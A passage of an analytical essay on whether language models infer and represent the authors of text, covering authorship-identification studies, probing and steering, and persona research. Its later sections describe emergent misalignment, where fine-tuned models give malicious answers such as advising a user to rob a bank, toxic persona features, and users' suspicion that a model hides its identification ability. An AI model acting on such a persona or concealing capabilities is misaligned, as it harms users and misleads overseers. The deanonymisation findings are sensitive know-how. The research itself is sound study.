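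The main reply is that a model need not learn everything that would lower its loss. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that human ability doesn't limit how well the task can be done. But he pointed out that people would also benefit from predicting lottery numbers, and we learn very little from that about what people can do. As with very rare kinds of author, most superhuman prediction skills would take up more of a limited network's capacity than the lower loss is worth. Kulveit added that the simplest way to predict someone's systematic mistakes may often be to reproduce the process that causes them, in which case a good predictor would be an imitator.

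Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, compared the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. A program must break the encryption to play perfectly, but it can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant the post only to rebut the argument for a ceiling, and his critics mostly agree with him on that point.

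Experiments support the reply. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) designed a very simple planning task on which models trained in the usual way failed. During training, a model always receives the correct earlier tokens, and it can use them as a shortcut to predict the next one without learning to plan. When it later has to produce the whole answer itself, the shortcut no longer works. The models therefore didn't learn to plan, even though the loss rewarded planning.

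Commenters on Yudkowsky's post also disagreed about chess. One, under the name titotal, argued that a model trained on every human game, with computer games removed, would learn to play human chess and that Stockfish would crush it. Tom Shlomi answered that a text may give the result before the moves, so one could prompt a good enough predictor with the statement that White wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each move is then proportional to

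P(move) × P(White wins | move)

Suppose that in some chess position, 90% of human players blunder as White and then win 10% of their games, while the other 10% play a strong move and win 60%. Stating in the prompt that White won raises the probability of the strong move from 10% to 40%, so a prompt can turn skill at prediction into better play. But a move that no human would consider still has a probability near zero. This fits titotal's answer that such a model might beat the best human but would still be matching patterns in human games.

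Christiano also asked how a model reaches a solution. It might solve a problem in order to predict what a person will write, or it might predict the steps of a person's reasoning and reach the solution that way. One could test this by comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story will end with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, and he thought copying human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work. If he is right, a model's capability depends partly on whose reasoning it can reproduce, and a broader prior over authors would give it more kinds of reasoning to draw on.

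## How well can models tell who wrote a text?

If predicting text gives a model a posterior over authors, we can look for it by asking the model about a text's author. The easiest questions concern a trait, such as whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Picking the author from a list of candidates is harder, and naming the author without a list is hardest. A high rate of correct answers shows that something in the texts shifts the model's probabilities towards the right author, but it doesn't show what. A writer's subject or fame may explain results that seem to come from recognising style.

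### Traits

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) presented what they called the first comprehensive study of how well pretrained models infer personal attributes from text. They concluded that models could do this on a scale nobody had reached before, and that neither anonymising the text nor the safety training of the time protected users effectively.

In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo essays that people had written for the dating site OKCupid in 2012, averaging 300 words per person. They recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer and compared it with a baseline that always gave each answer its share of the population. The model was right about gender 86% of the time and clearly beat the baseline on education and ethnicity. It did no better than the baseline on sexual orientation or on whether the writer was over 30. Dating profiles make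 the task easier because people describe themselves in them, and the training data may have included these profiles. The model was right about gender about 80% of the time on student essays, which were on set topics and too recent to be in the training data.

There are few human results to compare with these. The clearest come from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about training models without human labels. Each test pair contained one blog post by a man and one by a woman, based on the bloggers' self-reported gender, and the task was to pick the man's. A pretrained model that learned the task from labels it had generated itself scored 80%, as high as when it learned from the true labels. Five recruited annotators scored 60% on 100 test pairs and 54% on another 48.

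With 100 pairs, chance could move the human score by about ten points either way, which would still leave it well below 80%. The result shows that the model beat these five annotators. Five people are too few to show how well the best human judge would do, so the result doesn't establish Wen and colleagues' claim that the model's ability is strongly superhuman.

### A list of candidates

Authorship attribution is an old field whose usual task is to pick a text's author from a list. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) made the task difficult by using single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They collected 81 English novels from 1839 to 1937, three by each of 27 novelists, and trained language models on sentences from two of the three. On new sentences, the two largest models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, named the right novelist more than half the time, compared with 3.7% for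 guessing. They also beat two older methods based on word counts.

On books left out of training, the two models' accuracy was 24%, about 6.5 times chance. Much of the signal was therefore specific to the book rather than the author. Llama-3 also seemed to draw on novels it had memorised in pre-training, while Flan-T5 learned the styles during the experiment. When Hicke and Mimno altered the sentences, they found that word order mattered a great deal and that common function words were no more useful than content words. Punctuation and capitalisation helped distinguish authors but not genres.

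This is good evidence that one sentence can carry information about its author. We can't infer much from it about how wide a range of authors models know, since a well-read person could know the work of 27 novelists.

### Naming an author without a list

In an early demonstration, janus gave GPT-4's base model the text of two comments from LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, and measured the probability it assigned to each one's author. It assigned about 92% to Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, for his comment and about 6% to the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes for hers. Jacob Pfau replied that Gwern was a particularly easy case because he had posted more than 11,000 comments there. Pfau had tested GPT-3 on new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. After a rough correction for tweets that mentioned the writer's own name or organisation, he estimated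 its accuracy at about 10%.

The 6% posterior for Barnes doesn't identify her as the author, but it is still informative. If the forum had 10,000 equally likely commenters, each would start at 0.01%, and the comment would have raised her probability by a factor of 600.

Models' ability to identify authors became widely known in 2026 through *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, an article in The Argument by the journalist Kelsey Piper. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage about a television series from her unpublished draft, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. A friend got the same result from Claude on his own computer, so her account details did not explain it. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college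 application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names. A little-known blogger who repeated the test reported that Opus 4.7 identified him from two new paragraphs on a subject he had rarely written about. Another user tried eight texts and got four correct identifications, which he attributed more to the texts' content than to their style.

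In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) went beyond such anecdotes by testing models on 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time, with a fixed prompt asking who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. To rule out memorised text, they used only writing that was private or appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

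The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 researchers for the machine learning conference ICML in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities ever became public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, or 50% if abbreviated first names and missing middle names count as errors. Claude Opus 5.5 named 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. On 1,258 recent comments by 860 users of the discussion site Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31%, and Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, for 17%.

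Accuracy figures for different tasks are hard to compare because the number of possible answers varies so much. A result called Fano's inequality puts them on one scale. If M authors are equally likely and a fraction a of the guesses are right, the guesses must carry at least

log₂ M − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(M − 1)

bits of information about the author, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

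| Test | Possible authors | Correct | Chance | Least information about the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two posts is by a man, five people (Wen and colleagues) | 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.03 bits |
| The same, language model | 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| One sentence from a novel left out of training (Hicke and Mimno) | 27 | 24% | 3.7% | 0.4 bits |
| Reddit comment, Fable 5.2 (Desai and colleagues) | 860 | 31% | 0.1% | 2.1 bits |
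| ICML review, Fable 5.2 (Desai and colleagues) | 3,342 | 55% | 0.03% | 5.5 bits |

The figures for Reddit and ICML are approximate, since some people wrote more of the texts than others. They are also minimums, because the formula treats all wrong guesses as equally wrong, when in practice they are often close. When Piper gave Claude messages by a friend with almost no public writing, Claude named two other members of the same chat group. Both were close friends of the writer, so Claude had apparently recognised the group but not the individual.

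Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models which company's AI had written a text. Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. The three best detectors each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Detectors would make this mistake if their prior left out the true author, but Kimi K3's writing may also resemble Claude's, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's output.

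### What else identifies a writer

A text's topic can narrow down who wrote it. janus acknowledged that very few people had published detailed and perceptive comments about language models, the subject of the comments in the GPT-4 test. Desai and colleagues measured this effect on 34 new papers about language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. For 12% of the papers, one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, the figure rose to 53%. When they supplied the full text and asked who had written it, Opus 5.5 named an author for 76% of the papers. A precise description of the topic was therefore enough in about half of cases. The further gain from the full text doesn't necessarily come from style, because a full paper also contains references and methods.

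Some texts contain even plainer clues to who wrote them, such as citations of the writer's own work. Of 1,559 recent peer reviews from journals that publish them, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those 106 reviews and for 17% of the others.

Rewriting a text is a rough way to separate its wording from its content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon revise texts to disguise the author's style while preserving the meaning. On 398 private reviews by six researchers, the accuracy of both Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Wording seems to help a good deal in identifying who wrote a review, but very little with papers. However, a rewrite can remove identifying details as well as style, so these drops may overstate how much style matters.

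A model that can search the web can identify people from the facts in a text alone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each user's posts as a profile, removed names and links, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25. Given profiles of 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews, it offered names for 11, of which the researchers judged nine correct and two wrong.

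In both experiments, the agent worked from a summary rather than the person's own sentences, so writing style contributed little to its success. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their LinkedIn page are also easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. They argue that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals, and that models mainly make the work cheaper, at $1 to $4 a profile. This is useful evidence about privacy, but not much evidence about whether a model's prior is broader than a person's.

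Even without search, success depends heavily on how much a person has published. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the same forum during the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. It correctly attributed all the stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of those by writers without a profile there. Desai and colleagues also gave models only a name or username and asked how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of reviews by ICML reviewers whom it rated 3, and none by those it rated 0.

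More reasoning helped Fable 5.2 identify Reddit accounts that it rated as slightly familiar, raising accuracy from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. Accuracy on very familiar accounts hardly changed.

A network of limited capacity should do best on people who have published a lot. But the tests require a name, and a model could represent an ordinary writer accurately and in detail without having a name for them. Failure to name unknown people is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no information about them.

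The prompt can also influence the answer. One reader who tried to repeat Piper's test kept getting other writers' names, most of them from a list of favourite authors in his own settings. When he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Another reader suggested that asking a model to guess an author is itself a clue that the author is Piper, because few people do this and Piper has done it in public. Desai and colleagues largely avoid both problems by using the same prompt for thousands of writers and querying the models without any account information.

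People are also more likely to report a striking success than a failure. Gwern's website keeps a *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, named after the term base-model users coined for the ability. It lists items such as "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch", and none of the titles is about a failed identification. Such collections show that identification is possible, but one can't calculate a success rate from them. Repeating the same test gives a better idea of how much luck is involved. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right every time on 25% of the comments and wrong every time on 63%.

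Refusals, by contrast, can hide a model's ability to identify authors. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the blogger whom Opus 4.7 had identified found that the new model refused far more often and never named him when it did guess. Another writer found that it answered correctly on one text and failed on another. Some users thought post-training had taught the model to hide what it could infer. Others thought the model had declined more generally, since it also did worse on some unrelated benchmarks.

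The trials by Desai and colleagues can't settle the matter, but they show how much the way a model is accessed can affect the result. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the API.

A model's explanation of its answer doesn't resolve these questions. Piper found Claude's reasons "often absolute nonsense", even when it had named her correctly. Desai and colleagues had Argon use web searches to check 5,414 factual claims from models' explanations of ICML reviews, and it found support for 96%. But an explanation can be factually accurate and still not describe what produced the guess.

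### What a fair test would need

The claim that models learn a broad prior is about kinds of author, so a fair test should use ordinary writers whom no model could recognise by name. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark that nobody has built yet, recommends recruiting such people and scoring them separately from public authors. Models would infer a writer's traits or pick the writer from a short list, but would not be asked to name the writer without a list. Gender divides people into only two large groups, so native language, region and profession would be more revealing traits to test, especially in combinations that few people share.

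Topic has to stay fixed, because if nurses write about wards and farmers write about fields, a model can tell them apart without knowing anything about how either group writes. Every participant should therefore answer the same questions, as the students did in their essays, and the researchers should mask names, places and employers. Existing collections of text rarely allow this. In *AuthBench* (2026), a large multilingual benchmark, language, genre and length vary together, so a difference in scores may reflect where the texts came from rather than how hard their authors are to tell apart.

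Researchers should also run a conventional stylometric program on the same test, to show how well simple counts alone can identify an author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a hybrid system that gives a language model such counts along with the text, including average word length and the share of words that appear only once. If the counts didn't improve the model's answers, that would suggest the model already extracts the same information from the text.

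Scoring only the top guess throws away most of a posterior, as the result for Beth Barnes illustrates. A better score is the logarithm of how much the text raised the probability of the truth:

log₂ (probability after reading / probability before reading)

If ten professions are equally common, a model that assigns 40% to the right one gains log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits, and one that assigns it 5% loses one bit. Overconfidence lowers the average score over many writers, so the probabilities have to be calibrated, and the confidence that models report in words may not be. For example, on the public texts, Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time. *Truesight* suggests reading the probabilities of fixed answers directly, which would avoid this problem and many refusals, but several developers no longer let outsiders see enough of those probabilities.

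One could also measure the posterior without asking the model any questions. The test would compare a base model's loss on a page by an unknown writer when it follows another page by the same person and when it follows a page by somebody else on the same topic. The difference in loss measures what the model learned about the writer beyond the topic. The test needs no names, labels or answers from an assistant, and it applies equally to obscure and famous writers.

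A fair comparison also needs skilled human judges. Five annotators doing an unfamiliar task are a poor substitute for forensic linguists, editors or teachers who have marked essays for decades. The judges should practise with feedback, give their answers as probabilities and be paid for accuracy. They should judge writers from groups they know well and from groups they have never met. If the narrower version of the breadth claim is right, a good judge could match a model on the familiar groups, and the model's lead should grow as the writers become more remote from the judge's experience.

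## Do models represent the author internally, and do they use the representation?

A model that names the writer of a review when asked has inferred something about the writer from the text. If the idea of a prior over authors is right, the network also estimates what kind of person is writing during ordinary prediction, and the estimate changes the words it predicts next. Researchers test this by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text.

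### Probing and steering

At each token, a layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a vector a. A linear probe is a formula that reads a trait from this vector:

score = w · a + b

To build a probe, a researcher collects the model's activations on texts by known kinds of author, such as hobbyists and specialists, and fits the weights w and the constant b so that specialists' texts get high scores and hobbyists' texts get low ones. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about the kind of author.

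The network may still not use that information. Activations on a note about mushrooms will probably retain some trace of the technical term "hymenium", and a probe could identify specialists from that trace even if no later layer used it to infer who was writing. Even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input.

Steering tests for use. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations while the network generates text:

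a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. A common choice of v is the average activation on specialists' texts minus the average on hobbyists' texts. If adding v makes the network write Latin species names and subtracting it removes them, the direction affects the output. But a strong push can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and the resulting damage to the output may look like an effect of the trait.

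### Authors who disagree

Andreas tried both methods on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes, and the three types of author are equally common. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

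A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles, which is about as well as any reader could do. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, about one in 16 articles by an O-type author starts with five propositions from the same set. Those openings look exactly like the work of an A-type or B-type author, so a perfect reader would be right about 97.9% of the time.

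To test whether the network uses this representation, Andreas set its starting state to its average state on A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. Without the intervention, 31% of its articles were consistent with an A-type author. The result is easy to interpret because these authors differ only in what they believe, so the probe had nothing else to detect.

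Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The value of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. However, real authors differ in many ways at once, and a passing opinion about a product reveals little about what kind of person holds it.

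### Player skill in chess

Chess skill is a more lasting trait, and Elo ratings measure it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games between people on Lichess. The larger had 16 layers and 50 million weights. Both received only the moves, not the players' ratings.

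A probe then classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from the middle of the game. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, but also 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of the same size, so training explains only part of the accuracy.

Karvonen made a skill vector by subtracting the average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong ones. He then added the vector to the networks' activations, or subtracted it, while they played against Stockfish at its weakest setting, which has a rating of roughly 1300. The networks played 5,000 games in each condition. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves.

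| Network and starting position | Win rate without steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Almost any disturbance might make a network play worse, so the losses in the last column are weak evidence on their own, although more than 98% of the network's moves were still legal. The gains are stronger evidence, because damage rarely improves play. After random moves, the larger network's win rate rose by a factor of 2.6.

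Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. He ran the skill probe on 4,000 such games, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. But the probe was trained on ordinary games, so it may have been responding to positions unlike any in its training data. Steering recovered only about half of the win rate that each network lost after the random moves. The rest of the loss may be due to the difficulty of playing in unfamiliar positions.

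These results show that a model's estimate of the author can determine how much of its ability appears in its output, but they don't show that the estimate creates that ability. Adding a vector doesn't teach the network chess, so whatever produced the better moves was already in its weights. On normal boards, where nothing suggested weak play, the gain for the larger network was under three points. Karvonen thinks there was little room for improvement because the average player in the training games was rated 1690, already better than the network.

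The experiment also involved no change in breadth. In fact, if Karvonen's explanation is correct, breadth was partly responsible for the poor play after random moves, since the network had learned from weak players how weak players continue. A broad prior makes it more important to infer the right author, but that is different from making a model more capable. To test the capability claim in chess, one would have to train similar networks on wider and narrower ranges of players. (Whether a network can outplay everyone it learned from is a separate question.)

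Much of the network's ability helped it predict moves whoever was playing. Another set of probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, against 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the activations to delete a piece from the network's internal board, leaving the record of moves unchanged. With the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without it. Tracking the pieces helps to predict the moves of both beginners and masters, much as long multiplication helps to predict anyone's worked solution.

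### Truthful and untruthful sources

Sources of text also vary in how truthful they are. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful sources share other features, such as a formal style, and that a model can use these to infer whether the current text comes from a truthful source. They tested Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that are often answered with popular misconceptions.

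A probe used only Alpaca's activations on a question to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was about 65%. This is better than guessing but leaves plenty of room for other explanations. Joshi and colleagues think the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it. It may also have been detecting how hard the question was.

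They tested whether the model uses the representation by fine-tuning Alpaca instead of steering it. Training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to new, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on two collections of ordinary questions produced no improvement, so the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions. But "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and Alpaca could have learned to say it more often. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

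Joshi and colleagues' most informative experiment used invented arithmetic. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, and every equation began with a symbol that identified its author. In one version, some authors were truthful about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. In another, each author was truthful about only some operators. The researchers then added new authors, trained the network on how they used three operators, and tested it on how they used a fourth.

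The network extended each new author's habits to the fourth operator when the original authors fell into truthful and untruthful groups. Without those groups, it gave false answers even for the author who had been the most truthful so far. So a network can generalise from one trait of an author to another only if those traits go together in its training data, however many authors the data includes.

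Probes on the same network recovered the true answer to an equation at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever author the equation named. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then selects one based on the author. That fits the chess results, where the network also seemed to select among abilities it already had, based on the player it inferred. However, this network had only four layers and always received the author's identity, so it never had to infer who the author was.

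### Style in novels

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, looked for authorship in the activations of a one-billion-weight base model, Llama 3.2 1B. They cut novels into passages of up to 128 tokens and kept only the activations at the last token of each. With enough text, a linear probe on the deeper layers distinguished George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy. A non-linear probe identified which of 13 books a passage came from 75% of the time. Most of its mistakes were between books by the same author, as one would expect if the activations encoded something about the writer.

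It is unclear what that something is. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled all the tokens within the passages, a probe could still separate Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy, so vocabulary alone was enough. Hicke and Mimno found that word order mattered a lot, but their models had to choose among 27 novelists from a single sentence, which is much harder than telling two novels apart.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to rule out subject matter by having GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction on the same six topics, and a linear probe could still tell their writing apart. A probe that separated Flaubert's French from Victor Hugo's also worked just as well on English translations of the same novels. This result is more ambiguous, because translation preserves plot and setting and might also preserve an author's habits of thought. The study used probes but no steering, so it doesn't show whether the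 probed model used any of this information to predict the next word.

### The assistant as a character

The question becomes more practical in post-training, because developers want the model to write as one dependable character out of the many it can produce. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose, in their persona selection model, that post-training refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

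Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd behaviour. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine offered to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues explain such remarks as traces of the human characters from which the Assistant derives. These remarks are suggestive, but a network that had only learned common phrases about evolution would also write "our ancestors".

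Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. In one test, the text described a person about to flip a coin, with heads leading to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred and tails to one it avoided. The model had to continue the person's words, not the Assistant's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the base model usually stayed near 50%. Post-training had therefore changed predictions about events outside the Assistant's control, which shouldn't happen if it only selects a character for the Assistant. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model predicts other parts of the text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

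They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve something none of the characters wants, such as keeping users engaged. They expect heavier post-training to allow more behaviour that doesn't come from any character, but they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025.

### Emergent misalignment

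Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

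Marks and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the character the model infers. A person who inserts vulnerabilities into someone else's code is probably not a competent and well-meaning assistant. The table applies Bayes' rule to three kinds of character, using invented probabilities.

| Kind of character | Probability at first | Chance of adding a vulnerability nobody requested | Probability after three such replies |
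|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 98% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 20% | 17% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 90% | 83% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, all three characters will write it about equally often, so the probabilities hardly change. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts, without changing the code, does prevent broad misalignment. This is some of the best evidence for their interpretation. A simpler explanation is that the network learns to behave badly only when asked.

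Another result fits Bayes' rule less well. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A Bayesian who had taken the 6,000 insecure examples as evidence of malice would not change their mind after 120 secure ones. Fine-tuning may shift a model among characters it already represents, but the shift doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

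### Persona features and persona vectors

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how much more active they became on the test questions after training on bad advice, steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.

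The strongest of the ten features was most active on pre-training passages that quoted morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions of the model suppressed those answers. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in tests at that level.

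*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four models with public weights. Steering with single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in ordinary models to as much as 62%, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

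In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic instead started with a trait and looked for its representation. Their method needs only a description of the trait in words, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The resulting persona vector is a difference in means, like Karvonen's skill vector, and developers can use it to suppress a trait or to monitor a model for it. According to Marks and colleagues, the traits included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and the same vectors detected changes of character caused by prompts and by further training. This is what one would expect if prompts and training both changed a single estimate of who is speaking.

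### A map of characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to map the range of characters that three post-trained models could play. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, averaged its activations for each role, and looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default character was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

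Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation when playing its default Assistant character minus its average activation when playing other roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other identities completely. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

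The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them continue the words "My job is to", the models described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. They also mapped the main directions in one base model and found them nearly identical to those in its post-trained version. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the base model was processing answers that the post-trained model had written.

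Lu and colleagues also had other models play users in long conversations. Coding requests kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and discussions about AI consciousness moved them away from it. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. If the axis measured a posterior over one continuing speaker, earlier turns should also affect the position, so the axis may partly measure what kind of reply the latest message calls for.

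In a further experiment, they stopped activations from moving too far from the Assistant. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to bring out a harmful character, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Models normally answer such tests as the Assistant, so the restriction would have changed little, and this result isn't evidence that the inferred character is irrelevant to ability.

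### Authors or features of text?

Several of these directions may represent properties of text that many authors share. Of the ten features that Wang and colleagues selected, most concern sarcasm or fiction, and one responds to first-person narrative in general. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors. Steering with a satire feature could cause factual errors. A persona vector may also combine several properties. Marks and colleagues mention that the one for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

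One way to tell whether a model represents an author or only a feature of text is to change one trait and see whether others change with it. In the Alex Carter example, the steering vector contained no name or career, yet the model produced both, and they suited a debugger. In emergent misalignment, training on code changed answers about money and politics. If a model represents a kind of author as a set of features that usually occur together, the author and feature readings largely agree. A prior over such sets is still a prior over kinds of author, though it is much less than a model of each individual person.

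The other worry is that researchers found these directions because they were looking for them. A search through 2.1 million features for those that most increase misaligned answers will almost certainly find some, and features that make a model write like a villain will naturally be active on villains' speech. Marks and colleagues add that representations inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much of an assistant comes from pre-training.

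The main direction found by Lu and colleagues is less open to this objection, because it was the one along which the roles differed most, and nobody specified it in advance. However, they did choose the roles, with help from another language model. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation among the roles. We can infer little from the number of directions about how broad a model's prior is, because a few independent traits can combine to distinguish many characters, and averaging over 1,200 answers per role removes much of the finer detail.

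## How wide a range of people can models reproduce, and how accurately?

A model that identifies authors well may be poor at writing as them, just as readers can often recognise a lawyer's letter without being able to write one. Researchers test how well a model writes as other people by having it answer questions or write stories as many different people, and comparing the results with what such people really say.

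### Four measures of breadth

Suppose half the customers of a café are older and half are younger. Of the older ones, 70% order tea, 20% coffee and 10% water. Of the younger ones, 20% order tea, 70% coffee and 10% water. Overall, 45% order tea, 45% coffee and 10% water.

Coverage is how many of the answers that real people give the model also gives. Entropy is how widely and evenly the answers are spread:

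H = −Σ p(answer) log₂ p(answer)

It is 1.37 bits for the café, the same as for 2^1.37, or about 2.6, equally popular drinks. Resolution between groups is the average drop in entropy when one learns which group a person belongs to, here 0.21 bits. The fourth measure is the match to the real population. One way to express it is the total variation distance between the real shares p and the predicted shares q:

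distance = ½ Σ |p(answer) − q(answer)|

This is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have no answer in common.

| Orders | Coverage | Entropy | Resolution | Distance from real customers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 3 of 3 | 1.37 bits | 0.21 bits | 0 |
| Predictor that gives both groups the overall shares | 3 of 3 | 1.37 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor that gives older people tea and younger people coffee | 2 of 3 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.10 |
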